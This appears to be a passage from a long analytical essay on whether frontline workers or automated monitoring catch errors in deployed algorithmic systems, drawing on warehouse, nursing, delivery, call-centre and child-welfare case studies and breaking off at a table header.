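Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, 1 per cent of which are wrong, and workers flag 60 per cent of the wrong outputs and 5 per cent of the right ones. They flag 60 of the 100 wrong outputs and 495 of the 9,900 right ones, so only 60 of the 555 flags, about 11 per cent, are correct. These figures are invented, but the 60 per cent catch rate is not especially pessimistic. Searchers in Wolfe's experiment knew exactly what to look for and found 70 per cent of targets that were equally rare.

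Catching every wrong output would raise the share of flags that are correct only to 17 per cent. Cutting false flags from 5 per cent of right outputs to 1 per cent would raise it to 38 per cent. With the acceptance and rejection rates from Choudhury's experiment, the share would be about 3 per cent, although people who saw so few errors would probably reject fewer outputs, both right and wrong.

If each output were a yes-or-no decision and every flag reversed it, the workers would correct 60 errors and create 495 new ones, raising the total from 100 to 535. This would be an extreme version of the harm that In-Mind describes.

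A flagged fault is more likely to be real when several workers report it independently. Suppose that several drivers visit each pin on a delivery map and that 1 per cent of the pins are wrong. The odds that a given pin is wrong start at 1 to 99. If each driver flags 60 per cent of the wrong pins and 5 per cent of the right ones, each independent flag multiplies those odds by 12 (0.60 ÷ 0.05).

| Drivers who visit the pin, all of whom flag it | Odds that the pin is wrong | Probability |
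|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 to 99 | 11% |
| 2 | 144 to 99 | 59% |
| 3 | 1,728 to 99 | 95% |

A driver's visit that produces no flag is also evidence. If ten drivers visit a pin and only two flag it, the probability that the pin is wrong is about 0.1 per cent, lower than before anyone visited. This assumes that the other eight drivers were just as ready to report an error.

The table's figures also hold only if drivers make their mistakes independently. If half of the false flags came from something that misleads every driver, such as a confusing sign beside a correctly mapped entrance, three matching flags would be right only about 8 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a single flag. An analyst therefore needs to know why the drivers agree as well as how many do.

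### Automated monitors

Software avoids several of these weaknesses. A program can examine every case and apply the same threshold throughout, and it does not lose skill through disuse. It can also compare cases that no single worker sees together. Suppose a benefits system wrongly refuses 3 per cent of applicants in one group and 2 per cent in another. A caseworker who handles 100 people from each group would see, on average, three wrong refusals in the first and two in the second, a gap that chance often produces. The pattern would be clear over 100,000 decisions, provided someone had established which refusals were wrong.

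Sánchez describes a real failure of this kind, in which a sepsis model already in use was evaluated by outsiders and scored 0.63 for how well it ranked patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clinicians can recognise an alert that is plainly wrong for the patient in front of them, but nobody noticed in routine use that the predicted risks did not match the actual rates. The example is evidence against the existing monitoring as much as against the clinicians, because it took a separate study to expose the problem.

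Some of the best evidence for machine checking in live use comes from breast screening. Sánchez reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard double reading. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. However, the software helped to read images rather than audit another automated system. The evidence for monitors of deployed decision systems is much thinner. The review by Naveed and colleagues found too few tests in live use to show what share of system errors such monitors now catch.

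Monitors can supplement workers rather than replace them. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) recommends using AI as a parallel check on human work. In one of its illustrative cases, a person catches 80 per cent of hazards and a weak AI catches 60 per cent. If their misses are independent, only 8 per cent of hazards get past both (0.2 × 0.4). If the AI catches only hazards that the person would also have caught, 20 per cent still get past both.

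Independence is more plausible when the person and the software draw on different information. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues stress in *Accountability Capture* (2025) that computer records are representations, which depend on people's choices about what to record. If a delivery log has no field for a locked gate, a monitor that reads the log cannot detect that a gate was locked. A caseworker who checks a refusal against the same file as the monitor adds less than one who has met the claimant.

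### Reporting an oddity instead of certifying every output

Advocates of reporting can accept most of this and still defend their proposal. Green defines human oversight narrowly, as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output. Someone who certifies outputs must examine all of them and be right about nearly every one, whereas a worker who reports oddities can miss a fault at first and notice it days later, or a colleague can notice it instead. By then the worker may also have seen the result, and it is easier to judge what happened than to judge a prediction. This fits the distinction Gaube and colleagues draw between real-time and systemic oversight.

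False alarms also do less harm, since a mistaken report wastes an analyst's time but does not reverse a correct decision. Very few ASRS reports lead to an alert, yet supporters of the system consider it a success. At the ASRS average of roughly $24 per report, handling the 555 flags in the example would cost about $13,000, or $222 for each genuine error. That would be a low price for finding a fault in a sepsis alert, but a high one for finding an error that makes a parcel ten minutes late.

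The psychological evidence gives this reply some support. Choudhury and colleagues found that participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations but trusted them less than the right ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Asking people about their doubts might therefore have yielded useful information even from those who went along with bad advice. Caruso and colleagues' finding that rarity mainly raises the criterion also supports this reply.

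Lowering the criterion, however, also leads workers to flag more correct outputs. Under the standard model of signal detection, a worker who flags 60 per cent of wrong outputs and 5 per cent of correct ones could, with the same sensitivity, flag 80 per cent of wrong outputs and about 15 per cent of correct ones. In the example, the programme would catch 20 more errors but receive nearly three times as many flags, of which only about 5 per cent would be right. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well the analysts can sort and combine the flags.

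The reply is weakest where nothing looks wrong to the worker, as with the sepsis model's misstated risks. It also doesn't resolve Green's worry about legitimacy. An agency could use a reporting line to defend a system it should never have bought, just as the Austrian service points to its staff's review. Green's remedy, which would apply here too, would require the agency to show before deployment that its staff can spot the faults it expects them to report.

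## The case that workers lack the power to report

Many researchers who study algorithmic management from the worker's side worry less than Green about whether staff can spot a system's faults. They think staff already spot plenty of them but have good reasons to keep quiet. The software that sends a driver to a locked gate may also set the driver's pay, rate the driver's work and determine whether the driver gets more. On this view, a new reporting channel will collect few reports until workers can use it without risking their income.

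Most of the evidence comes from ethnography, in which researchers interview people at length and observe them over months or years. This helps researchers explain why someone hides a workaround, but it is a poor way to count how many people do.

### Ride-hailing drivers and their forums

Min Kyung Lee and colleagues coined the term "algorithmic management" in 2015, in a study that included interviews with 21 Uber and Lyft drivers. The drivers used online forums to work out together how the software assigned rides and rated people. A year later, Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark published a nine-month study of Uber drivers, based on forum posts and seven interviews. Drivers with a problem wrote to a support service, which often replied with template e-mails. Such an exchange might correct one fare, but it is a poor way to reach the people who maintain the software.

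Both studies were small, and the apps have changed a lot since, but Enriquez's later account describes drivers in a similar position. An Uber driver who avoids a dangerous street may lose rating points from a passenger who notices only that the ride was longer, so the bad route is recorded as bad driving. Enriquez also claims that most workers in comparable conditions lose their jobs for disobeying "optimized" instructions, but gives no number of interviews to support this.

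### Two years among Amazon warehouse workers

Warehouse workers, unlike drivers, have managers on the floor. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes two years of research on Amazon's US warehouses. Cheon read three online communities run by workers, at first for two or three hours a week and later, in two intensive periods, for at least 20 hours a week. She also interviewed 16 non-managerial workers from 16 warehouses in 12 states, for 81 minutes on average. Access to the warehouses was restricted, so the findings about the software rest on what workers said. People who post in such forums may also be unusually curious or unhappy. Many of the people Cheon approached refused to talk. Some cited their non-disclosure agreements, and others did not believe she was independent of Amazon.

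Amazon measures each worker's rate in units per hour. According to forum posts, a new picker, who fetches items from the shelves, has to pick more than 200 an hour, and 420 in peak season. If a worker scans nothing for a few minutes, the tracking system starts to record "time off task". Nearly all the interviewees said that the system often gets the record wrong. Scanners log people out in the middle of a job. When a conveyor stops, the system counts the delay against the people working on it. One worker found that the system had recorded an hour of work as a break. These errors matter because, according to one interviewee, workers are dismissed instantly for more than two hours of time off task.

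A manager can correct the record. The worker explains the gap, and the manager either clears it or issues a warning. The outcome depends partly on how well the two get on, as the worker with the phantom break acknowledged. But the manager corrects only the entry, and nobody in these accounts corrects the tracker, so even telling a manager the whole story does not amount to a report about the tracker. One interviewee added that managers sometimes edit hours to improve their own figures, so their changes do not always make the record more accurate.

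Workers also have workarounds, which they call "tricks". If the software assigns a picker a path with the items too far apart, the picker logs out for about five minutes until the system assigns the path to someone else, then logs back in and hopes for a better one. Another picker prints the shelf and item barcodes and scans them all from one spot, because the software would otherwise send people back and forth on the same trips. A worker with ten copies of a book to shelve scans one copy and the shelf ten times, then shelves them all at once.

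Each trick reflects a fault that workers have noticed in the software, such as badly planned paths or needless trips. But the trick also distorts the data that might have revealed the fault, so an analyst would see a fast picker and a long path that somebody eventually completed.

Some workers would keep quiet even if they had nothing to fear, which complicates the argument from power. Cheon and Erickson interpret the tricks using the work of the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory and noticed that he and his colleagues had turned beating the quota into a game. Players absorbed in winning stop questioning the rules. A picker who knows how to get rid of a bad path has less reason to complain about bad paths, and may lose an advantage if Amazon fixes them.

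### Why a useful observation stays hidden

The best evidence that the software plans badly is that logging out produces a better path, and a picker who offers that evidence admits to using the trick. A picker could complain about long paths without mentioning the trick, but would have to leave out that evidence. Cheon and Erickson expected that their interviewees had held back some tricks that Amazon could detect and block. They also considered whether publishing the others might stop workers from using them, and judged this unlikely because most of the tricks help to keep rates high. If workers are guarded with an academic who promises anonymity, they will probably disclose even less on a company form.

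Reporting also takes time, which counts against people whose output the system measures by the minute. At 200 units an hour, a picker who spends five minutes on a report picks about 17 fewer units, or 35 fewer at the peak rate. Those five minutes may also show up as a gap that the picker has to explain.

Telephone nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health provider, describe similar pressure in The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026). Seven current and former nurses said that calls of more than 15 minutes routinely bring criticism or a meeting about performance. One of them, Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, stayed on the line for over an hour with a suicidal patient until the police arrived, knowing that this would distort her average for weeks. As a union steward, she has sat in on meetings where managers found that a colleague had done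 everything right except keep the call short. Kaiser denies that it uses average call time to assess performance, and Alvarez Sanchez has not seen anyone fired over it. But nurses act on what they believe about the system, and another nurse, fearing a reprimand, cut short a conversation with a woman who had just learned that she was dying. A nurse with that fear is unlikely to spend ten minutes describing a software fault.

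Some workers have no one to report errors to, and others have a manager who cannot change the output either. In a 2024 survey described by Advisory Board (2024), 40 per cent of nurses at sites where software predicts patients' outcomes and risks said that they could not modify the scores to reflect their own judgement. Locking the scores may be sensible if staff would usually make them worse, as the evidence on overrides suggests they sometimes do. But it also means that the data contain no record of nurses' disagreement for an analyst to use.

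### What delivery platforms learn from resistance

Companies can learn from workers who never report anything. In *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) studied this from the company's side through 37 interviews with 17 current and former managers and technical staff from ten food and grocery delivery platforms.

The managers usually began with something odd in the data, such as a courier who had completed an implausible number of orders. One said that a problem might take a week or two to show up. The managers then checked whether their own system was at fault, compared explanations, and classed the behaviour as gaming, fraud or industrial action. Their response depended on the company's priorities. One manager recalled that in 2015 and 2016 nobody cared about fraud because the business was growing.

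Some couriers learned that the pricing software raised the fee for an order after enough of them rejected it, so one platform capped the fee at £45. Others faked their GPS position, and platforms tightened location checks on all couriers, including those who had done nothing wrong. A platform introduced a two-digit handover code to stop couriers from marking undelivered meals as delivered. A manager there said that the problem fell from about 2 per cent of orders to about 0.2 per cent. One platform disciplined couriers with a notice, then a warning, then a temporary block, then a permanent one.

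Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that couriers who exploit a flaw end up testing and debugging, unpaid, the software that controls them. The problem for oversight is that the platform learns how couriers got round the system but may never learn why. If the software prices an order too low because it has underestimated the distance, couriers will keep rejecting the order, and in the data this looks the same as an attempt to push up the fee. A cap discourages the gaming but leaves the wrong distance in place. Even without fear of punishment, a courier has a reason to keep quiet if they expect that speaking up may bring tighter controls on everybody.

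Strikes got a different response. One manager said that no automated system could fix a strike and that the company had to understand what was going on, and some platforms now talk to couriers' representatives. Workers who act together can therefore get companies to listen, but they may not gain much leverage. Another manager said that a strike just before Valentine's Day lost the business "like 13k", which was "peanuts" to it.

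### Blame and the moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gives another reason for workers to stay silent. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the person closest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. She compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

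One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a control panel light suggested it had closed, because the light showed only whether the signal to close had been sent. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water. They received much of the blame, although designers and managers had decided what the panel would show. The operators did make mistakes, and the idea of a crumple zone does not excuse every operator. Applying it fairly requires establishing what the person could have known and done.

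If blame works like this, a report can harm the worker who files it. Suppose a nurse reports on Monday that a sepsis alert misses certain patients, then relies on it on Tuesday because the ward has nothing else. If a patient is then harmed, the report shows that the nurse knew about the fault. It could also help the nurse, since it proves that somebody warned the hospital. Whether it hurts or helps depends largely on who keeps the record and whether the nurse has a copy. NASA partly solves this problem for pilots by returning a dated strip to each person who reports.

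Uncertainty about blame is a prominent theme of *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a study for the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the technology industry. Drawing on focus groups, the study argues that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested AI tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error. It supports this with a union survey and press reporting, which suggest that the complaint is common but don't measure how often the problem occurs. Scientific American similarly describes nurses who saw an imperfect product become policy and then had to deal with its faults themselves. The study opens with a fictional nurse, based on the experiences of several real ones, who spends a week looking for anyone able to override the scheduling software.

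### Timpani, a scheduling tool for nurses

Much of the recent argument concerns Timpani, scheduling software that HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital chain in the United States, developed with the software company Palantir. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) summarises an investigation by Wired. HCA has introduced Timpani at roughly 130 of its 190 locations since 2023. Nurses told Wired that it regularly schedules too few staff or too few experienced ones, especially on Sundays, and often ignores their preferences. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida, requested 50 shifts over four months and got a different one more than half the time. On some recent shifts, all four of her colleagues were junior, and she said she had to delay care for the sickest patients while she guided these colleagues. Nurses in the AI Now study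 made a related complaint, that the software had made them work six shifts in a row, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026).

HCA replies that nursing leaders make the final decisions, that it improves Timpani in response to nurses' feedback, and that claims about cutting staff at patients' expense misrepresent the tool. An HCA executive writes that Timpani has greatly reduced the time managers spend on schedules and increased staff retention, and that more than 98 per cent of schedules include a mix of skill and experience. In HCA's own magazine, a unit coordinator says that Timpani makes it easier to enter preferences and change shifts. She runs a fairly small team, and the magazine acknowledges that scheduling gets harder in larger ones.

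The two sides' figures conflict less than they seem to. HCA says that Timpani schedules nurses on an average of 1 per cent of the days they have asked to have off. Lee Barker, a nurse in Missouri, says that within a year practically every nurse at their hospital had had to work such a day. If each request carried an independent 1 per cent risk, a nurse who asked for 100 days off would have a 63 per cent chance of having to work at least one of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At a hospital where the risk was 3 per cent, the chance would be 95 per cent. The average across the chain can therefore be low even if nearly every nurse at one hospital has had to work a day they asked to have off. Retzloff and Barker are both leaders in National Nurses United, the union in dispute with HCA, so their accounts need checking against the schedules.

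Outsiders would have difficulty making that check. The union represents about 10,000 of HCA's 100,000 nurses and says the company has refused its requests for information about the technology. Angelique Russell, a former data science manager at HCA, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired her for raising concerns about Timpani and routinely deleted data needed for an audit. HCA had not formally responded in court when Wired reported on the case. If the allegation is true, even someone with technical expertise and access to the system could not safely report a problem with it.

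Nurses also said that some local managers could at first edit Timpani's schedules, but that staff now have to flag a problem shift to a central team in Nashville, which reviews appeals without speaking to them. A central team is well placed to notice the same fault at several hospitals, as NASA's analysts are, but it can hardly learn why a shift was unsafe without talking to the nurse who worked it. Moving the decision to Nashville also creates the conditions for a crumple zone. Palantir stresses that its customers are responsible for their data, policies and decisions, and HCA points to its nursing leaders, who, nurses say, can no longer change the schedule themselves.

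### Scores that workers cannot check

Workers who do not know how a system should work may be unable to tell when it has made an error. Call-centre staff are often in this position. For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 UK call-centre workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives from eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3 per cent of agents were under constant voice recording, which typically includes software that scores the sentiment of each call. Representatives said these scores could change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40 per cent.

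Some agents saw their scores drop after the software arrived and could not find out why. Developers and managers told them that the software analyses only the technical content of a call. Many representatives doubted this and suspected that it penalises certain accents or disadvantages neurodivergent staff. They may be right, or they may have invented a pattern to account for scores that nobody would explain. Agents who hear only their own calls cannot test the idea, and many managers also seemed to understand little about the scoring.

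Call centres differ in how easily an agent can get a manager to review a badly scored call. Pannini and Benassi found that workers felt less negative about the software where they could challenge scores more easily and a manager could correct mistakes. They base this finding on interviews and give no figure for it. Employers who allow challenges may also treat their staff better in other ways, so the review process may not be the cause. The finding also doesn't show that the scores became more accurate, since a manager may raise one agent's score without changing the model. But a successful challenge does produce a labelled example of an error, which the provider could use if somebody passed it on.

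### Bargaining, access to data and workers' own audits

Those who see power as the main obstacle want workers to have a say before employers introduce the software. 404 Media reports that the California Nurses Association, which is bargaining with Kaiser for 25,000 nurses, has demanded a role at every step of development and the power to decide whether and how employers deploy AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, many American unions ask only to take part in deployment and do not oppose the technology, and even the nurses' union does not reject it outright. Pannini and Benassi found that British employers often consulted workers' representatives only after deciding to adopt a system, when pay and discipline were no longer open for discussion.

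Bargaining can give workers a protected way to report, much as agreements between railways, unions and the regulator do through C3RS. It works best where workers are already organised. Cheon and Erickson found little collective action among the warehouse workers they studied. Platforms in most countries treat couriers as self-employed, so formal procedures for settling disputes usually don't cover them.

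With access to data, a union could compare scores across accents, or schedules across hospitals, and distinguish a real fault in the system from chance. Employers have reasons to refuse, since the data may concern patients or colleagues, and workers who know exactly how a score works can manipulate it. Kaiser says it withholds details of its internal technology for security and operational reasons. Whether workers are legally entitled to such data varies by country.

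Workers can also collect the data themselves. In 2020 Shipt, an American grocery-delivery company, began to replace its pay formula, $5 plus 7.5 per cent of the order's value, with an algorithm whose workings it did not disclose. Willy Solis, a Shipt shopper, suspected that some people were earning less. Shoppers worked with Dan Calacci, a doctoral student at MIT, and the labour group Coworker to set up a service that accepted screenshots of pay receipts by text message. Software extracted the figures and compared each payment with the amount due under the old formula, which was $12.50 for a $100 order. More than 200 shoppers took part, and about 40 per cent of those in the analysis had taken a pay cut.

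The Shipt study shows that workers can establish a pattern without seeing the code if they have a benchmark. Pooling receipts gave them evidence that no single shopper had, just as several drivers' flags on one map pin are stronger evidence than a single flag. But the participants were volunteers, and shoppers who had lost money had more reason to join, so the share with pay cuts may be higher in the study than among all Shipt shoppers. The method would also be hard to copy where workers' screens show patients' records or claimants' files.

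### Whether complaints about pay and hours are about errors

The Shipt audit found that many shoppers earned less, but Shipt may have meant to pay them less. Knowing that people dislike a result does little to help an engineer find faults. Nurses from HCA hospitals called a protest in Tampa for 2 December to demand an end to the Palantir contracts and claimed that staffing cuts were the aim, according to WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026). If that claim is right, any staffing cuts the software makes are intended and are not errors.

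The objection is correct about some grievances, such as a low fee that follows the platform's own policy, and bargaining is a better way to deal with those than a fault report. But a complaint about money or hours often contains a factual claim that someone could check:

| Complaint | A system error if | Not a system error if |
|---|---|---|
| The tracker recorded my work as a break | The worker was working | The worker was on a break |
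| The scheduler put only junior nurses on my shift | An experienced nurse was available and the software missed it | The hospital had no one else to send |
| My call score fell for no reason | The software misread an accent | The agent left out a required step |
| The fee for this delivery is too low | The software used the wrong distance | The platform chose to pay less |

A deployer's own account of a system's purpose can help settle such cases. HCA says it wants the right skills and experience on each shift, so a shift of junior nurses may be a system error by the company's own standard, whatever else the union wants from the dispute. Some complaints about scheduling software have nothing to do with pay or hours. At Rayus Radiology, which uses a different scheduling tool built on the same Palantir platform, internal documents seen by Wired described requests linked to the wrong patients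 and tests that did not match doctors' orders. Rayus says the broad characterisations do not fairly reflect its safeguards.

Pay also gives people a strong reason to check the system's work. A warehouse worker will probably notice a missing hour long before an analyst does, and can often explain what happened during it. But a courier has no reason to complain about being overpaid, so grievances are a lopsided sample of errors. Workers with more power would probably report more of the errors that hurt them. Reporting errors that hurt only a patient or claimant would still depend on the worker's conscience, and on someone having the time to listen.

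## Do workers catch errors that monitoring misses?

To answer this question, researchers need a record of how workers responded when a live system gave wrong outputs. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has such a record. Its child-welfare hotline introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016, and a software fault then showed staff wrong risk scores for months.

### A risk score built on missing data

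When a teacher, relative or neighbour rings the hotline, a call screener decides whether to "screen in" the referral, which means sending someone to investigate. The screener hears the caller's account and can look up the hundreds of items in the family's county records. The tool condenses these records into a score from 1 to 20. One model predicts whether a child will be placed outside the home, another predicts whether someone will refer the child again, and the tool displays the highest score from either model for any child in the household. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool marks the referral as a mandatory screen-in, but the screener can still close it with a supervisor's approval.

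The fault was that some of the database queries feeding the live score returned zeros instead of the real counts, so the tool could score a family with several past referrals as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what each score should have been and compared it with the score on the screen. They excluded referrals that had no score, that the law requires the county to investigate, or that concerned a family already under investigation. This left 11,802 referrals, many of them covering more than one child.

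The screeners did use the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of referrals before and after its introduction, but chose different ones. Among referrals that deserved the mandatory label, the share they screened in rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent for investigation almost 60 per cent of those that the tool had underestimated and around 30 per cent of the others. If they had simply followed the score, referrals with the same score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whether or not that score was right. Even when the placement score on a high-risk referral was more than 12 points too low, screeners sent it for investigation as often as one that carried the mandatory label.

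The investigations suggest that these were good decisions. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that investigators never see the score, so their findings are a fairly independent check on it. Among investigated referrals with a shown score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for services in more than half of those the tool had underestimated, compared with 15 per cent of the rest.

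Screeners corrected scores that were too high less often than scores that were too low, which makes sense because wrongly closing a case may leave a child in danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that screeners corrected overly high scores, except among the highest ones. Screeners sent 66 per cent of all referrals with the mandatory label for investigation, and 57 per cent of those that had the label by mistake. The same paper cites a study of Maryland courts that found the opposite pattern. People had miscalculated some of the recommended sentences, and for violent offences judges tended to follow recommendations that were too low and discount those that were too high.

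### Good decisions without a diagnosis

None of this shows that a screener realised the score was broken. A screener could read the records, estimate the risk on the same 20-point scale, and average that estimate with the displayed score. Suppose two families both have a displayed score of 13, but the correct scores are 13 and 19. If the screener reads the records accurately, the averages are 13 and 16. The riskier family would then be more likely to be investigated, even though the screener never suspected a fault and so had nothing to report.

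The hotline's staff were well placed to work like this because they had heard the call and could open the correct records even while the tool was reading zeros. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

The screeners had little chance of finding the fault, because the screen showed them a score and none of the inputs behind it. A screener who saw "past referrals: 0" on the screen and six referrals in the file would have known at once that something was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, which implies that the screeners had not found it. But they add that staff with a convenient list of inputs might also have stopped opening the files, in which case they would have missed more of the underestimated cases.

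Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) re-analysed the episode under the same title and qualified the earlier results in two ways. First, the fault did not affect referrals at random. Among referrals with the same correct score, those for which the tool had displayed too low a score were riskier than the rest, and their odds of ending in services after an investigation were about 2.8 times as high. Part of the gap between 60 and 30 per cent may therefore reflect differences between the families that even a correct score would have missed. The screeners still deserve credit, but the gap is a poor measure of how well they detect a fault.

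The other qualification is that the re-analysis counted only 41 mistaken mandatory labels. The rate of 57 per cent therefore has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and the drop from 66 per cent could easily be chance. The comparison is also a weak test, because referrals that deserve the label are riskier on average than those that get it by mistake. Screeners who were swayed by the label could still investigate the mislabelled referrals less often. When Fogliato and colleagues compared the mislabelled referrals with similar ones that had no label, the label seemed to push screeners towards investigating, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. This suggests automation bias, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

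The fault was also much easier to see in the data as a whole than in any one referral. In the re-analysis, only 2,458 of the 10,946 scores shown after the launch matched the recalculated ones, and 1,958 (69 per cent) of the 2,849 referrals that should have carried the mandatory label did not. But Rittenhouse and colleagues write that the fault affected only a small fraction of referrals. The two descriptions are partly compatible, since most errors were small and some mismatches arose only because the county updated a family's records after the call, but a fault is hardly minor when about two-thirds of the highest-risk referrals lack their label.

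Monitoring could have caught the fault. The developers had trained the tool on correct records, so comparing live inputs with the training data should have revealed far too many zeros, and re-running a sample of old scores would have revealed the mismatch directly. A schema check would have let the zeros through, because many families have no past referrals. According to Fogliato and colleagues, the county eventually discovered the fault. Screeners limited the harm in the meantime, but on this evidence they did not find an error that good monitoring would have missed.

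### The same hotline with the scores corrected

A tool can also be wrong when the software works as designed. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) used corrected scores to estimate that the tool alone would have screened in 67.9 per cent of Black children and 50.0 per cent of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. Screeners who used the tool screened in 50.2 and 43.1 per cent, which cut the gap to 7.1 points.

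This comparison makes the screeners look slightly better than they were, because using the tool alone would have led to more investigations overall. When Fogliato and colleagues held the number of investigations constant, the gap between referrals involving Black children and all others was still 15 points for the tool alone, compared with 9 for the screeners. They found no sign that screeners treated the score differently depending on a child's race. The gap shrank because screeners also considered things other than the score. In an example from GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a screener checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs, and said that a prison term from ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today."

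It is unclear whether the screeners were more accurate than the tool. Stapleton and colleagues first calculated that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0 per cent of children, compared with 46.5 per cent for screeners using the tool. The county then pointed out problems in the dataset, including an unreliable identifier for individual children. With better data, the figures became 48.4 per cent for the tool and 50.4 per cent for the screeners, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer claim that either was better. They also object to this measure of accuracy, because the tool predicts whether a child will later be removed from home, while screeners are deciding something else. A screener's disagreement with the score therefore does not necessarily mean that the system made an error.

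The screeners also had blind spots that the tool helped to correct. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 79,725 referrals from before and after the tool's launch. Before the launch, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral involving a Black child than one involving a white child, and the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Screeners also became less likely to close a high-risk referral about a child whom the county then removed from home within six months. Two of the paper's three authors built the tool under contract to the county, so an independent replication would be useful. The result is compatible with that of Stapleton and colleagues, who compared screeners using the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them with screeners working without it.

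According to their paper, screeners almost never learn what happened to a family after they made their recommendation, except in rare cases of a death or near-death. A screener could therefore work with a misleading score for years without any sign of it, whereas a driver finds out within minutes that a map pin is wrong.

The staff did have suspicions. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. The tool had been in use for five years and still caused tension. Screeners relied on it more or less depending on what they knew about the family, what they thought the tool could do, and how pressured they felt to follow it. According to the summary of these findings in Saxena and Guha's *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), the staff had received minimal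 information about how the tool worked, thought it unreliable because it behaved unexpectedly, and made a group game of trying to understand it. People in this position may well notice something odd, but they can't tell a broken query from a model that is working as designed. Saxena and Guha's own two-year study of another child-welfare setting found that caseworkers did unrecognised "repair work" to keep cases moving when algorithms disrupted them.

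### Doctors checking AI-written notes

Hospitals increasingly use AI to draft medical notes and ask doctors to correct them. This is a favourable test for the worker, because the doctor has usually met the patient, can look at the chart and has the job of finding mistakes. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes an October 2026 preprint on a trial of this arrangement in a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge papers either assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model. The analysis covered 117 of them, 58 with AI drafts.

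Doctors removed 18 of 22 statements that the model had added without support, but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly. The numbers are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95 per cent intervals are roughly 61 to 93 per cent for the unsupported statements and 13 to 48 per cent for the abbreviations. A doctor who has just examined the child can easily spot an invented symptom. A wrong expansion is harder to spot because it reads as a fluent medical phrase, and the doctor has to remember or look up what the ambiguous letters meant.

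The model made these errors while drafting papers for real patients, so they are more realistic than errors planted by researchers. Most were minor, and reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the final medical records as having serious consequences. Families understood the papers about equally well in both groups. The trial took place in a single department, and a department with sicker patients or less time might get worse results.

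It also shows how easily a hospital could misread its own monitoring. The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, which would look like diligent review on a dashboard. Yesil points out that counting edits doesn't measure the errors that reviewers missed. Finding those requires comparing the final note with the source.

Other research on medical notes fits this pattern. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, an analysis of notes drafted by software from recorded consultations, found that clinicians often corrected names, doses and details of tests, which they are likely to know. *For the record*, a review of the field, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. But it warns that omissions are harder to spot, because the reader has to realise that something is absent. A doctor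 reading a tidy paragraph about a patient's medicines may not notice that an allergy is missing.

Checking is harder still when the worker has no separate source for the answer. In Choudhury's experiment, the nurses and doctors accepted half of the wrong recommendations, which they could compare only with their own diagnosis. The hotline screeners had a much easier task because they had a caller on the line and could open the correct file in a few clicks.

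### When nobody is sure

ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit that has begun collecting reports of AI errors, asked 124 people whether they had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading. Thirty-one per cent had, 34 per cent had not, and 35 per cent were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

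The survey can't show how often AI tools go wrong, because it did not count outputs or check whether the suspected errors were real. It also reveals little about frontline workers, because most respondents were leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. The most useful figure is the 35 per cent who could not say whether they had seen an error, even though their job is to know about errors. Good monitoring, or regular reports from the wards, should give a hospital's safety staff a clearer picture.

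### Which errors are visible to whom

Together, these studies suggest that whether workers catch an error depends more on what they can compare the output with than on how alert they are. The table applies this to five kinds of error. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence above, and some would differ between workplaces.

| Kind of error | Example | What a worker can see | What monitoring can see |
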